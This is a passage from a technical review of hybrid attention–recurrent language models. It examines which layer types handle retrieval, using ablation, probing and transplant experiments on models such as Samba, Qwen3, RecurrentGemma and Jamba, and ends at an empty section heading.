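Lee and colleagues compared sequential and parallel hybrids at 430 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each model had equal numbers of Mamba and attention layers, with a 2,000-token window for attention, and trained on 100 billion tokens. The sequential hybrids were better at recall from shorter contexts, while the parallel hybrids were better at recall from longer ones.

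The researchers attribute this to how the layers interact. In a sequential hybrid, each type of layer works on the other's output, and the attention and recurrent layers came to produce very similar outputs. In a parallel hybrid, the outputs stayed more distinct, especially in the early and middle layers, which may let each branch keep information that the other lacks.

However, the parallel hybrids did well at long-range recall only when their branches were merged suitably. Averaging the two outputs gave weak recall. The best version used an additional attention layer that took its keys and values from Mamba's output, so part of its advantage may come from the extra attention rather than from running the branches side by side. The design also makes it harder to credit retrieval to one layer type, because the attention layer retrieves information that Mamba has already processed.

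In the Meta comparison, the parallel design did slightly better than the sequential 1:5 model, with a loss of 2.728 compared with 2.735 and an accuracy of 54.7% compared with 53.3%. Two of the parallel model's 13 layers split their heads between attention and Mamba-2, and the other 11 were pure Mamba-2.

Bae and colleagues also let a parallel model learn how much weight to give each branch. It gave more weight to Mamba in the early layers and to attention in the middle ones. For individual tokens, it gave more weight to attention at syntactic boundaries and to Mamba when joining fragments of words. This is some of the most direct evidence from training experiments for the local-mixing claim. However, a branch's weight only shows how much the model uses it at a given token. Mamba could have a large weight in the middle of a word while also carrying information from a thousand tokens earlier.

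### Can a sliding window replace the recurrent layers?

If recurrent layers only combine nearby tokens, attention layers that see only nearby tokens should be able to replace them. If the model is worse with this replacement, the recurrent layers were doing something that these attention layers cannot do, though it did not necessarily involve distant tokens.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test in *Samba*. Samba (not to be confused with Jamba) is a Microsoft hybrid that alternates Mamba layers with attention layers over a 2,048-token window, with an MLP after each. They compared it with a model with windowed attention throughout and one with larger MLPs in place of the Mamba layers. All the models were trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the table gives their perplexities at two context lengths.

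| Model | 0.4B, 4,096 tokens | 0.4B, 16,384 tokens | 1.3B, 4,096 tokens | 1.3B, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samba (window and Mamba) | 10.06 | 9.57 | 7.32 | 6.96 |
| Mamba only | 10.70 | 10.24 | 7.47 | 7.15 |
| Window only | 11.12 | 10.57 | 7.60 | 7.21 |
| Window, with MLPs for Mamba | 10.95 | 10.41 | 7.81 | 7.42 |

Models with windowed attention in place of Mamba had higher perplexity, by about 10% at the smaller size and 4% at the larger one, well above the reported fluctuation of 0.3%. But the gap was no wider at 16,384 tokens than at 4,096. If Mamba's main advantage were access to information from beyond the window, we would expect the gap to grow with text length. Mamba may instead be better than windowed attention at local processing, or at processing that depends little on distance.

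Samba's advantage also depends on the type of recurrence. At about 1.3 billion parameters, replacing Mamba with either of two other recurrent layers gave perplexities of 7.58 and 7.56, barely better than the 7.60 of the window-only model.

After brief fine-tuning on texts of 4,000 tokens, Samba could retrieve a passkey hidden anywhere in a text of 256,000 tokens, while a model with only windowed attention failed beyond 4,000. Each windowed attention layer can carry information at most one window further, so covering 256,000 tokens would take about 125 of them. Only 12 of the 48 layers in the 1.7-billion-parameter Samba are attention layers, so the passkey must have travelled most of the way through the recurrent layers.

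This contradicts both the local-mixing claim and the exclusivity claim for hybrids with short attention windows. The test is easy because the model has to keep only one item, which recurrent models can often do on their own. In a hybrid with full attention, training puts less pressure on the recurrent layers to learn long-range storage.

In the Meta comparison, the sliding-window model had 3 full-attention layers and 13 layers with a window of 512 tokens, plus access to the first 64 tokens of the text. The sequential hybrid had 2 full-attention layers and 11 Mamba-2 layers. After training on the same amount of text, the sliding-window model had a loss of 2.741 and the hybrid 2.735, so short windows did nearly as well as recurrent layers for predicting ordinary text.

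The sliding-window model did not do as well as the hybrid at retrieval. In the needle test, it did poorly on numbers outside its window and the start of the text, even though it had one more full-attention layer than the hybrid. After fine-tuning, it scored 48.6 on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, compared with 54.9 for the hybrid. The two were level at about 52 on TriviaQA, another question-answering test.

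This result is evidence that recurrent layers can help with retrieval even when full attention is available. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement, because the number of full-attention layers also changed, and a window longer than 512 tokens might have closed the gap. The result also doesn't show how the recurrent layers help. They might carry the number to be retrieved themselves, or make entries easier for the full-attention layers to find.

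### Which layers of a transformer need to keep attention?

Developers can also make a hybrid from a trained transformer by keeping full attention in some layers and replacing the rest with recurrent ones. This takes much less compute than training from scratch, but they have to choose which layers to keep, and there are more than a million ways to choose seven layers from 28.

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, proposed a method called FlashMorph:

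1. Give every attention layer a recurrent substitute and train the substitute to imitate that layer's output.
2. Mix the two outputs in each layer $l$ with a gate $\alpha_l$ between 0 and 1:

$$H_l=\alpha_l H_l^{\text{full}}+(1-\alpha_l)H_l^{\text{rec}}$$

3. Freeze everything except the gates. Train them on long texts that contain ten passkeys, with a loss that penalises both deviation from the original model and the use of full attention:

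$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda\sum_l\alpha_l$$

4. Keep full attention in the layers with the largest gates, use the recurrent substitutes elsewhere, and train the resulting hybrid to recover quality.

The second term in the loss pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate stays high only if replacing that layer's attention would noticeably change the model's internal activations at the answer.

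The researchers used FlashMorph to choose which seven of the 28 layers in Qwen3-1.7B, a transformer, would keep full attention. On the hardest of three needle tests, with 128,000 tokens of text, the resulting hybrid found the needle in 94.4% of cases, compared with 16.4% for a hybrid with seven evenly spaced attention layers. Both hybrids had the same recurrent layers and recovery training, so the difference came from the positions of the attention layers. The advantage largely disappeared in a 30-billion-parameter model, where even spacing did better on two of the three tests at the same text length.

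Position had little effect on commonsense questions. In another test of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, FlashMorph's choice of positions raised average recall from 58.1 to 68.1, while commonsense accuracy fell from 62.9 to 62.1. This fits the specificity claim, though commonsense questions are short and may depend little on attention in any position.

In the follow-up paper *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that FlashMorph evaluates each layer under artificial conditions. Every layer receives its input from the original transformer, so errors from one substitute layer never reach the next. The model's weights also stay frozen, although later training will change them. Their method, FlashMorph2, draws random sets of layers, runs each resulting hybrid from start to finish, and updates the layer scores and model weights together.

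The team then varied the number of full-attention layers in Qwen3-1.7B. The recurrent layers were either Gated DeltaNet or gated linear attention, which decays old entries but does not overwrite them. RULER is a set of 13 long-context tests, eight of them needle tests.

| Full-attention layers (of 28) | RULER, Gated DeltaNet | RULER, gated linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 60.1 |
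| 7 | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| 14 | 80.7 | 76.9 |
| 28 (original) | 87.7 | 87.7 |

Four attention layers recover most of the performance the model loses when it has none, which supports the claim that converted models need attention. But on the hardest needle test with several competing keys, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid with seven attention layers did far worse than the average suggests, scoring 12.8 compared with the original transformer's 98.4. Some full attention therefore does not guarantee exact retrieval when many entries look alike. Recovery training used only about 2 billion tokens, so longer training might help.

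The next table compares the attention-layer positions chosen by FlashMorph2, FlashMorph, three older methods (KL-LS, PostNAS and HALO) and two weakened versions of FlashMorph2. All the results are for Gated DeltaNet with seven attention layers, and layers are numbered from 0.

| Method | Layers that keep full attention | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| FlashMorph2 | 6, 11, 16, 17, 19, 20, 21 | 74.5 |
| FlashMorph | 1, 6, 11, 13, 14, 16, 21 | 73.1 |
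| KL-LS | 6, 11, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 71.7 |
| PostNAS | 0, 6, 9, 11, 19, 21, 25 | 69.7 |
| FlashMorph2 with frozen weights | 0, 1, 2, 11, 16, 21, 26 | 69.6 |
| HALO | 2, 3, 6, 11, 14, 21, 25 | 68.7 |
| FlashMorph2 without end-to-end runs | 20, 21, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 | 44.9 |

All five full methods keep layers 6, 11 and 21. If each had picked seven layers at random, the expected number of layers common to all five would be about 0.03. These three layers probably do something in Qwen3-1.7B that a recurrent substitute reproduces poorly.

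But the other choices vary a lot, and quite different sets of layers score within a few points of each other. FlashMorph and FlashMorph2 agree on only four of seven layers, and their scores differ by 1.4 points. The value of keeping attention in one layer seems to depend on which other layers keep it. The lowest-scoring set has all its attention in the last eight layers. Lan and colleagues attribute this result to errors that build up over the first 20 layers, which are all recurrent, before any attention layer can correct for them.

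Several of the methods keep attention layers at or near the front, where Bae and colleagues found attention harmful. The two findings may be compatible. Qwen3 learned to use attention in its early layers, so replacing it there disturbs all the later layers, whereas a hybrid trained from scratch can adapt to wherever its attention layers are placed. The chosen positions therefore mainly reflect where this transformer relied on attention.

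They may not carry over to other sizes of the same model. In Qwen3-8B, each method keeps attention in nine of 36 layers and replaces the rest with layers that use a simpler recurrence. FlashMorph, FlashMorph2 and HALO agree only on layer 24, which is about the overlap expected by chance. A whole layer may also be too coarse a unit, since some conversion methods keep only individual attention heads. A converted hybrid can also score well while making little use of its new recurrent layers, so a good score does not show that the two layer types share the work.

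## How can a claim about what a layer type does be tested?

A hybrid's benchmark scores measure the whole model, so they don't show which layers contributed to an answer. To find that out, researchers inspect a trained model's internal activations or change them while it runs. Inspection is easier, but researchers can show that the answer depends on a component only by changing the activations.

### Attention weights and probes

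The easiest method is to look at the attention weights. Suppose a prompt lists people with their room numbers and ends with the question "Which room is Ann in?" If an attention head puts 90% of its weight on the 5 in "Ann 5", it is probably reading Ann's room number. But later layers may not use that information, as with the head in Jamba that attended to the labels of example reviews. And since the weights always sum to one, a head must put weight on some tokens even when it has nothing to look up.

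Recurrent layers have no attention map. Researchers can reconstruct something similar for Mamba-2, because its output is also a weighted sum of earlier values. But each reconstructed weight depends on the overlap between a key and a query, so unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative and need not sum to one. In RecurrentGemma, each entry of the recurrent state decays at its own rate, so a token doesn't have a single weight. A sharp attention map next to a blurred recurrent one is therefore poor evidence that only attention layers retrieve information from earlier tokens.

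Probing works for both layer types. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as the name of the person a question is about. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the activations contain that information. But the probe has its own weights and may use a pattern that no later layer uses. For example, if an activation consists of two numbers, the first of which encodes the name, and later layers multiply that number by zero, the probe can predict the name perfectly even though the number cannot affect the model's answer.

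A probe can read information from an activation even when that information does not affect the model's answer. In three hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested, a probe could still read the looked-up name after the last attention layer, but copying the activation into another prompt no longer moved the answer towards that person's entry. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

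### Ablation

Ablation shows whether the trained model needs a component for a task. The result depends on what the experimenter replaces the component's normal output with. Suppose one number in a layer's output is 6 when the question is about Ann and 4 when it is about Bob.

- Zero ablation sets the number to 0. This removes the difference between Ann and Bob, but also the 5 or so that the layer adds on every prompt and that later layers may have learned to expect.
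- Mean ablation sets it to the average over many prompts, here 5. The constant part stays and the information about the name goes.
- Resampling replaces it with the layer's output on another prompt, so the number is always 4 or 6. Only this method always inserts a value that the layer really produces. However, a 4 in a prompt about Ann can actively mislead the model, and accuracy may then fall further than it would from missing information alone.

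The token positions at which attention is turned off also matter. If attention is off during the whole prompt, the model may fail because it never connected Ann with her room. If attention is off only at the last token, the model processes the earlier tokens normally and loses only what attention does when the model answers.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, relied mainly on mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, because replacing it with zeros may push a model into states it never otherwise enters. They studied heads whose average output conveys which task the examples in a prompt illustrate, such as naming a country's capital. Ablating the highest-ranked heads in Mamba-2, a purely recurrent model, hurt performance about as much as it did in the other models. But when the researchers added the heads' average outputs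 to prompts without examples, Mamba-2 barely improved, unlike the others. This suggests that Mamba-2 needed those heads for some reason other than conveying the task. Ablation alone would have missed this, because it shows that a model needs a head but not what the head contributes.

### Transplants and clamping

A transplant tests what an activation carries. Its power comes from choosing two prompts so that each hypothesis about the activation predicts a different answer. Kale and colleagues used pairs like this one:

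1. The donor prompt asks where the ball is. The ball belongs to Alice, and line 14 says that Alice is in the office.
2. The recipient prompt asks where the pen is. Its list puts Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen (on line 14) and Carol in the hall.
3. The experimenter copies the donor's vector for the last token into the recipient, at the input of one layer, and lets the recipient run on.

If the vector carries the finished answer, the recipient should move towards "office". If it carries the name Alice as a key for a lookup that is still to come, the recipient should move towards "garden", and if it carries a line number, towards "kitchen". No hypothesis predicts "hall", which serves as a baseline. Write $\Delta\ell(c)$ for the change in the logit of answer $c$, the score from which the model computes its probability. The effect of the key is then

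$$\kappa=\Delta\ell(\text{garden})-\Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

The subtraction matters because a transplant can raise the scores of all places at once. The places also swap roles from one pair to the next, so a general preference for the word "garden" cannot be mistaken for a lookup.

Kale and colleagues also used a version of resampling called causal scrubbing, in which they replaced the donor with others that shared only its key. If only the key matters, any such donor should have the same kind of effect.

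Clamping tests which component the transplanted information went through. The experimenter repeats the transplant but holds one component at the output it gave in the recipient's normal run. If the shift towards "garden" disappears, it depended on that component. The opposite test, injection, inserts only that component's changed output into an otherwise normal run to see whether this is enough to cause the shift. Together, these tests can identify both the information that changed the answer and the component it went through, which makes them the strongest of the methods described here. But they require carefully matched prompts, so researchers have mostly used them on short artificial lists.

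### Single and double dissociations

Ablation remains the usual way to compare whole layer types. If switching off attention harms retrieval more than another task, attention may be specialised for retrieval, or retrieval may just be the more fragile task. Neuropsychologists have the same problem with brain injuries. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, recounts how Hans-Lukas Teuber dealt with it in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes can impair the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, perhaps only because the visual ability is more vulnerable. Teuber therefore wanted a second patient with damage elsewhere and the reverse pattern, and called the combination a double dissociation.

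In a well-known example from memory research, a patient called HM could repeat short lists of digits but could not form new long-term memories. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. The leading theory in the 1960s was that memories had to pass through short-term storage to reach long-term storage, and KF's case was strong evidence against this.

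The table applies the idea to a hybrid model, using invented scores. "Grammar" stands for any task that needs no retrieval. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer.

| Condition | Retrieval: accuracy | Retrieval: odds | Grammar: accuracy | Grammar: odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing off | 90% | 9 | 99% | 99 |
| Attention off | 60% | 1.5 | 90% | 9 |
| Recurrence off | 80% | 4 | 70% | 2.3 |

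The first two rows alone give a single dissociation, in which attention seems to matter more for retrieval if we measure accuracy and more for grammar if we measure odds. Switching off attention lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on retrieval and 9 on grammar, but it lowers the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 6 on retrieval and 11 on grammar. Accuracy and odds contain the same information, and neither is the obviously correct scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the general point that such a score matters only for what it reflects about an underlying quantity, so the conclusion depends on how the score maps onto that quantity.

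The third row allows a comparison within each task. Retrieval is worse with attention off than with recurrence off (60% against 80%), while grammar is worse with recurrence off than with attention off (70% against 90%). This pattern is a crossover, and it also holds for the odds (1.5 against 4 for retrieval, 2.3 against 9 for grammar). It holds on any scale that gives better performance a higher number, because such a scale can change the size of the gap between two scores but not which score is higher. The two differences still have to be larger than the noise.

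A double dissociation can occur without a crossover. A model whose layers are all interchangeable might score 95% on both retrieval and grammar when intact, 90% on retrieval and 70% on grammar after light damage, and 20% and 40% after heavy damage. Light damage harms grammar more and heavy damage harms retrieval more, so this is a double dissociation, even though the model has no specialised parts. There is no crossover, because the heavily damaged model is worse at both tasks than the lightly damaged one. Davies credits the psychologist Tim Shallice with showing that different amounts of damage alone cannot produce a crossover, as long as more damage never improves performance. This matters for hybrids because switching off all the recurrent layers usually does more damage than switching off the few attention layers.

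### Can double dissociations arise without separate modules?

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged an artificial network that pronounced written words through their meaning. No part of the network was reserved for concrete or abstract words, yet damage in two places had opposite effects. Removing 20% of the connections on the direct path from spelling to meaning mainly impaired its reading of abstract words. Removing 70% of the feedback connections, which refine a first rough guess at the meaning, mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Davies explains that concrete words have more features of meaning, so the network had learned to rely more on feedback for them.

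Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the two damaged places did contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, so the disagreement is only about whether to call them modules. That choice of name hardly matters for hybrids, because attention layers and recurrent layers are separate parts by design. But Plaut's result limits what a crossover can show. A crossover can show that retrieval depends more on attention and another task depends more on recurrence, but not that the recurrent layers play no part in retrieval, as the exclusivity claim requires.

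Double dissociations can also arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the apparent double dissociations in their single-route network were the extremes of a normal distribution. Davies describes a later study in which 13,720 copies of one network each lost a random 1% of their connections. In 126 copies, performance on regular verbs survived while performance on irregular verbs collapsed, and in one copy the reverse happened. Two copies drawn at random would form a double dissociation only about 1.3 times in a million, but anyone who searches all the copies for the clearest pair will find one. Bullinaria adds that such reversals tend to vanish in larger networks, where no single unit has much influence.

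Researchers studying hybrids are most likely to mistake a chance result for a real effect when they test hundreds of heads or layers one at a time and report the most striking. They can guard against this by choosing the components on one set of prompts, testing them on another, and comparing them with random sets of the same size. Switching off a whole layer type doesn't require searching for components in this way.

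Davies answers these objections by treating a double dissociation as evidence rather than proof. It favours whichever explanation makes it more likely, and researchers have to weigh it with everything else they know.

### Confounds and their controls

Recurrence may look more important than attention in Qwen3.5-0.8B merely because switching off all the recurrent layers removes 18 layers, while switching off all the attention layers removes only 6. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* therefore also removes equal numbers of randomly chosen layers as a control. But three quarters of the layers are recurrent, so six random layers include on average 4.5 recurrent layers and 1.5 attention layers. Removing six recurrent layers would be a cleaner comparison for removing the six attention layers.

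How much of the model is removed also depends on what counts as a layer. In the same experiments, switching off a layer in Qwen also removed its MLP, while switching off one branch of the parallel hybrid Falcon-H1 left the MLP running. Setting only the mixer's output to zero would leave the MLP running in both models.

Layer type is also tied to depth. The first layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B is recurrent and unusually important. When five random sets of six layers were switched off, the set that included this layer raised perplexity to about 204,000, while the other four gave an average perplexity of 350. Comparing the effects of switching off all recurrent layers and all attention layers is therefore unfair, because only the first removes this layer. A fairer test compares layers at similar depths, for example each attention layer with the recurrent layer just before it. This is easy in parallel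 hybrids, which have both types at every depth.

An intervention can also create activations that the model never normally produces, and these may work through connections that are otherwise idle. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. Unit 1 receives the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output but always stays at 0. Unit 3 carries the input to the output. If the weight from unit 2 to the output is 2 and the other connections have weight 1, we get:

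| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 3, with a partial transplant from input 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The partial transplant copies only the component along the direction in which units 1 and 2 rise together. The output changes to 5, which makes it look as if the network stores its input along this direction, but the change went through unit 2, which does nothing in a normal run. One check is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output (here unit 1) and repeat the transplant. The effect then disappears, because unit 2 has the same value in both normal runs.

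*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from the same work that used a real language model. Transplanting one direction in an MLP cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while transplanting the MLP's whole output gave −8% on the same measure. The paper also mentions a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

Copying whole vectors, as Kale and colleagues did, avoids this illusion because unit 2 would stay at 0. But a natural vector can still be out of place among activations from another prompt. Researchers can also measure how far the altered activations lie from natural ones. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this for three common methods, using the distance between two natural samples as a baseline. All three methods produced activations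 that exceeded this baseline distance, even though models often behave as intended under such interventions.

Later layers may compensate for an ablation. Suppose layer 10 normally adds 4 to the right answer's logit and layer 20 adds 2. With layer 10 off, the answer is missing from the residual stream when layer 20 reads it, and layer 20 adds 5 instead. The total falls only from 6 to 5, so layer 10 seems to matter little, although it normally contributes most of the total. If layer 20 is clamped to its usual output, the total falls by the full 4. Neuropsychologists usually assume that brain damage removes parts of the mind and adds no new ones, but Davies points out that patients can still recover a skill by using their intact parts in a new way. Similarly, a language model's remaining layers can change their outputs after an ablation, even though their weights stay fixed.

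Switching off a component may reduce performance only slightly because another component compensates, so a small loss does not show that the component normally does nothing. Researchers can check for compensation by switching off the component and its suspected backup together. Kale and colleagues used a related method on a recurrent layer whose contribution stayed hidden as long as an earlier attention layer had the key. They removed the key before the attention layer and then tested the recurrent layer.

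The opposite error is also possible. Switching off an early recurrent layer may corrupt the input to an attention layer. Retrieval then fails even though the recurrent layer does no retrieval itself and contributes only in the broad sense. An experimenter can test for this by restoring the attention layer's normal output while the recurrent layer stays off. If the model then answers correctly, the damage went through the attention layer.

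If removing either layer type drops a model's score to the floor of a test, the test cannot show which loss was worse. Guessing gives 25% on a test with four options, and a score on open questions cannot fall below zero. In *Component Ablation*, switching off either layer type took Qwen3.5-0.8B to zero on a set of maths problems. Easier questions or a milder ablation can raise the scores enough to compare them. Another option is to measure the probability of the right answer, which keeps changing after the model has stopped getting anything right. The intact model also has to perform well enough before the ablation. For example, Kale and colleagues tested only models that answered at least 60% of the prompts correctly.

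Most tasks require several abilities. In a needle test, the model has to understand the question, find the fact and write the answer in the right form. The pure Mamba model in the Jamba experiments often failed to use the right form when it labelled film reviews. To separate these abilities, an experimenter can ask the same question with the fact either just before it or thousands of tokens earlier. If an ablation harms only the distant version, the model can still understand the question and format its answer. The experimenter can also compare the logits of a few candidate answers, so that the model doesn't have to write one.

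### What must a claim about layer types show?

The four claims about hybrids each need different evidence:

- Necessity: exact retrieval fails with attention off, and fails more than with equally many recurrent layers off at similar depths. The model can still understand the question and answer in the right form.
- Exclusivity: retrieval stays intact when the recurrent layers' outputs come from a prompt that asks for a different item and attention runs as usual.
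- Specificity: with attention off, the model still does well on tasks that need no retrieval, including tasks that depend on distant text.
- Local mixing: the model loses little when its recurrent layers can pass on information only from the last few tokens.

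## What does a trained hybrid lose when one layer type is switched off?

The claim that only attention layers retrieve comes mainly from ablations of the trained hybrids RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. All three lost almost all ability to find a sentence in a prompt when researchers switched off their attention layers. This is good evidence that these models need attention to retrieve, but much weaker evidence about the recurrent layers, because the researchers never switched those off. Later experiments on other hybrids tested both, and ordinary text prediction suffered more without recurrence than without attention.

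### Retrieval without attention

Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, first tested RecurrentGemma-2B. The model processed each prompt normally, and they switched attention heads off only while it generated the answer. With every head off, it failed the needle-in-a-haystack test completely, but the general quality of its text fell only modestly. With two of the ten heads in each attention layer still on, it retrieved almost as well as before.

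Michalak and Abreu extended the test to all three models. The needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco, hidden in essays by Paul Graham. They used 100 prompts, combining ten lengths of up to 4,096 tokens with ten positions for the needle. A word-for-word copy earned five points, a copy with corrected grammar earned four, and key phrases earned up to three. Their accuracy figures are the average score as a share of the maximum, so a model could get 60% by finding every needle but never copying the whole sentence.

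To decide which heads to keep, Michalak and Abreu ranked them by the entropy of their attention weights:

$$H=-\sum_i w_i\log_2 w_i$$

The researchers kept the $k$ heads with the lowest entropy in each attention layer and set the output of the others to zero. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 tokens has 10 bits. Low entropy does not prove that a head retrieves anything, since a head that always attends only to the first token also has an entropy of 0. The researchers did not compare their selection with randomly chosen heads.

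Jamba has 32 heads in each attention layer. Its score stayed perfect with as few as 27 heads, declined gradually until about six were left, and then collapsed. RecurrentGemma-9B has 16 heads per layer, and its score collapsed at about two. The smaller RecurrentGemma needed only one head, and its score rose as heads were removed, so some of its heads seem to have been lowering the score.

The headline result of near-perfect retrieval with 15% of the heads is for Jamba with five heads per layer. "Near-perfect" is generous, since *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, Michalak's thesis on the same experiments, reports a needle score 16.4% below the intact model's in this setting. With no heads, both RecurrentGemma models scored zero, and the thesis reports about 3% for Jamba. That is 15 points out of 500, which could come from a few stray phrases.

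Repeating the context and question made no real difference when attention was off during generation. The test was fairly favourable to the recurrent layers, because attention was on during both readings and those layers could have stored whatever it retrieved.

### Is this complete segregation?

Michalak and Abreu's results show that retrieval needs attention. They also conclude that the models show "complete functional segregation", with the recurrent layers contributing nothing to retrieval, but their results do not rule out such a contribution.

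Later experiments have found that recurrent layers contribute to retrieval in other hybrids. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), early recurrent layers re-encode each token's identity and later ones build the query that attention uses. Kale and colleagues found that recurrent layers after the last attention layer can retrieve an item from their own memory. Training also doesn't always confine retrieval to the attention layers. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes hybrids in which the recurrent layers learned retrieval first and attention then mostly failed to learn it.

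The result may not extend to hybrids with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers, because the models tested were RecurrentGemma, which has a recurrent state that a query cannot search, and Jamba, which uses the original Mamba layer.

Even the necessity result has a gap, because the ablation may have damaged the models too badly for them to answer any question. The RecurrentGemma models without attention scored zero on every prompt, although the shortest prompts had only 250 tokens and some needles stood right next to the question. Purely recurrent models can usually copy over such distances, as the phone-book tests showed. Michalak infers that the recurrent layers of a hybrid never develop even the "fuzzy memory" of purely recurrent models, but damage from the ablation could also explain the zeros. With attention off in both phases, RecurrentGemma-2B responded to the question about San Francisco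 by repeating "I am a programmer." Mean ablation or measuring the probability of the needle's words would have been a gentler test.

### What else does Jamba lose?

If the specificity claim is right, a hybrid without attention should still do well on tasks that need no retrieval. Michalak and Abreu tested this in Jamba with two sets of benchmarks. GLUE tests basic language understanding, such as whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, given here with five worked examples in the prompt. Both benchmarks are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers right after the prompt, so they switched attention heads off while the model read the prompt.

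| Attention heads on in each layer | Change on GLUE (points) | Change on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 32 | −9.1 | about −6 |
| None | −6.6 | about −42 |

The small loss on GLUE fits the specificity claim but is not strong evidence for it, because most GLUE tasks offer only two or three answers, so a damaged model can still score well by guessing. Jamba also did slightly better on GLUE with no attention than with five heads per layer. A partly working lookup may be worse than none, since the remaining heads can pass misleading information to later layers.

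Without attention, Jamba's MMLU score fell by 42 points, to near chance. Michalak and Abreu interpret this as a sign that harder tasks need retrieval, which would be consistent with the specificity claim. This is plausible because a model has to retrieve the letter of the right option from the prompt, and Bick and colleagues found that disabling a single head used for this can ruin the score. But the same loss would occur if attention also did other work that MMLU needs. A version of the exam that doesn't depend on option letters would help separate the two explanations.

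The result with five heads is more favourable to specificity, since MMLU fell by only about six points with most of the attention removed. According to the paper's abstract, 84% of MMLU performance remained, but the thesis reports a relative loss of 7.4%, which leaves about 93%. The 84% figure matches what remained of the needle score, so the two may have been mixed up. Either way, the experiment shows that Jamba can do without many of its heads, but the remaining five could still serve several functions.

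### Why does the intact RecurrentGemma-2B miss half the points?

In another experiment, Michalak and Abreu changed what the attention heads of RecurrentGemma-2B attended to instead of switching heads off. They masked the needle, masked everything else, or gave all the needle's tokens equal weight. The table shows the needle scores for combinations of these changes across the two phases.

| Attention during prefill | Normal in generation | Needle hidden | Needle only | Needle only, equal weights |
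|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.3% | 3.7% | 85.7% | 3.7% |
| Needle hidden | 63.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Needle only | 70.6% | 0.1% | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| Needle only, equal weights | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Off | 68.8% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |

Scores collapse whenever attention to the needle is blocked during generation, so the model reads the answer from the needle's entries in the KV cache as it writes. Making the attention weights equal lowers the scores just as much. At the start of generation, the weight peaked on the exact token the model had to write next. If the peak moves along the sentence as the model copies it, equal weights would mix the sentence's words together, and the model would lose the information about which one comes next.

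The unmodified model, whose score is at the top left, earned only half the points. Its attention window of 2,048 tokens may explain some of the loss. The prompt lengths and needle positions were evenly spaced, so about 19 of the 100 needles fell outside the window. Missing only those needles would have given a score of about 81%, so the window explains at most about 19 of the roughly 50 missing percentage points.

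The scoring could account for much of the rest. A model that answered "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day" would get three points out of five, even though it had found the needle and answered the question. If it gave that answer for each of the 81 needles inside the window and missed the others, it would score 48.6%, close to the actual result. Distraction is another possibility, because restricting attention to the needle during generation raised the score to 85.7%.

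The model also did not lose every needle outside the window. When the researchers hid the needle during generation but not during prefill, the remaining 3.7% came from prompts of at least 2,387 tokens. The workshop paper places these needles inside the window, but Michalak's thesis places them outside it. The map of results supports the thesis. Prompts of under 2,048 tokens fit entirely inside the window, so they should have worked too if the surviving needles were inside it. The 3.7% also comes to about one point for each needle outside the window.

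Michalak suggests two ways this information could have survived. First, the implementation applied the window only during generation. The model produces the first word of the answer at the end of prefill, before the window took effect, and that word may have helped it produce the rest. Second, other entries in the KV cache may have stored some information about the needle. The experiment also cannot rule out a third explanation, that the recurrent state carried the information.

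The bottom-left score is more relevant to the exclusivity claim. With attention off during the entire prompt and on during generation, the model scored 68.8%, more than when it was intact. Only the recurrent layers could combine information from different tokens while the prompt was being processed, so anything the attention layers later needed from the cache, apart from the tokens themselves, must have come from the recurrent layers. Attention still did the lookup, but it could use entries the recurrent layers had prepared.

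However, this score is hard to reconcile with another result from the same model. When Michalak and Abreu removed just a few heads during both prefill and generation, retrieval fell below 20%. They attribute this to errors in the KV cache, but switching off all attention during prefill should corrupt the cache at least as much. Removing heads during generation alone did no harm, so the removal during generation does not explain the difference. Until someone repeats these runs, neither prefill result is strong evidence.

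### Switching off each type in turn

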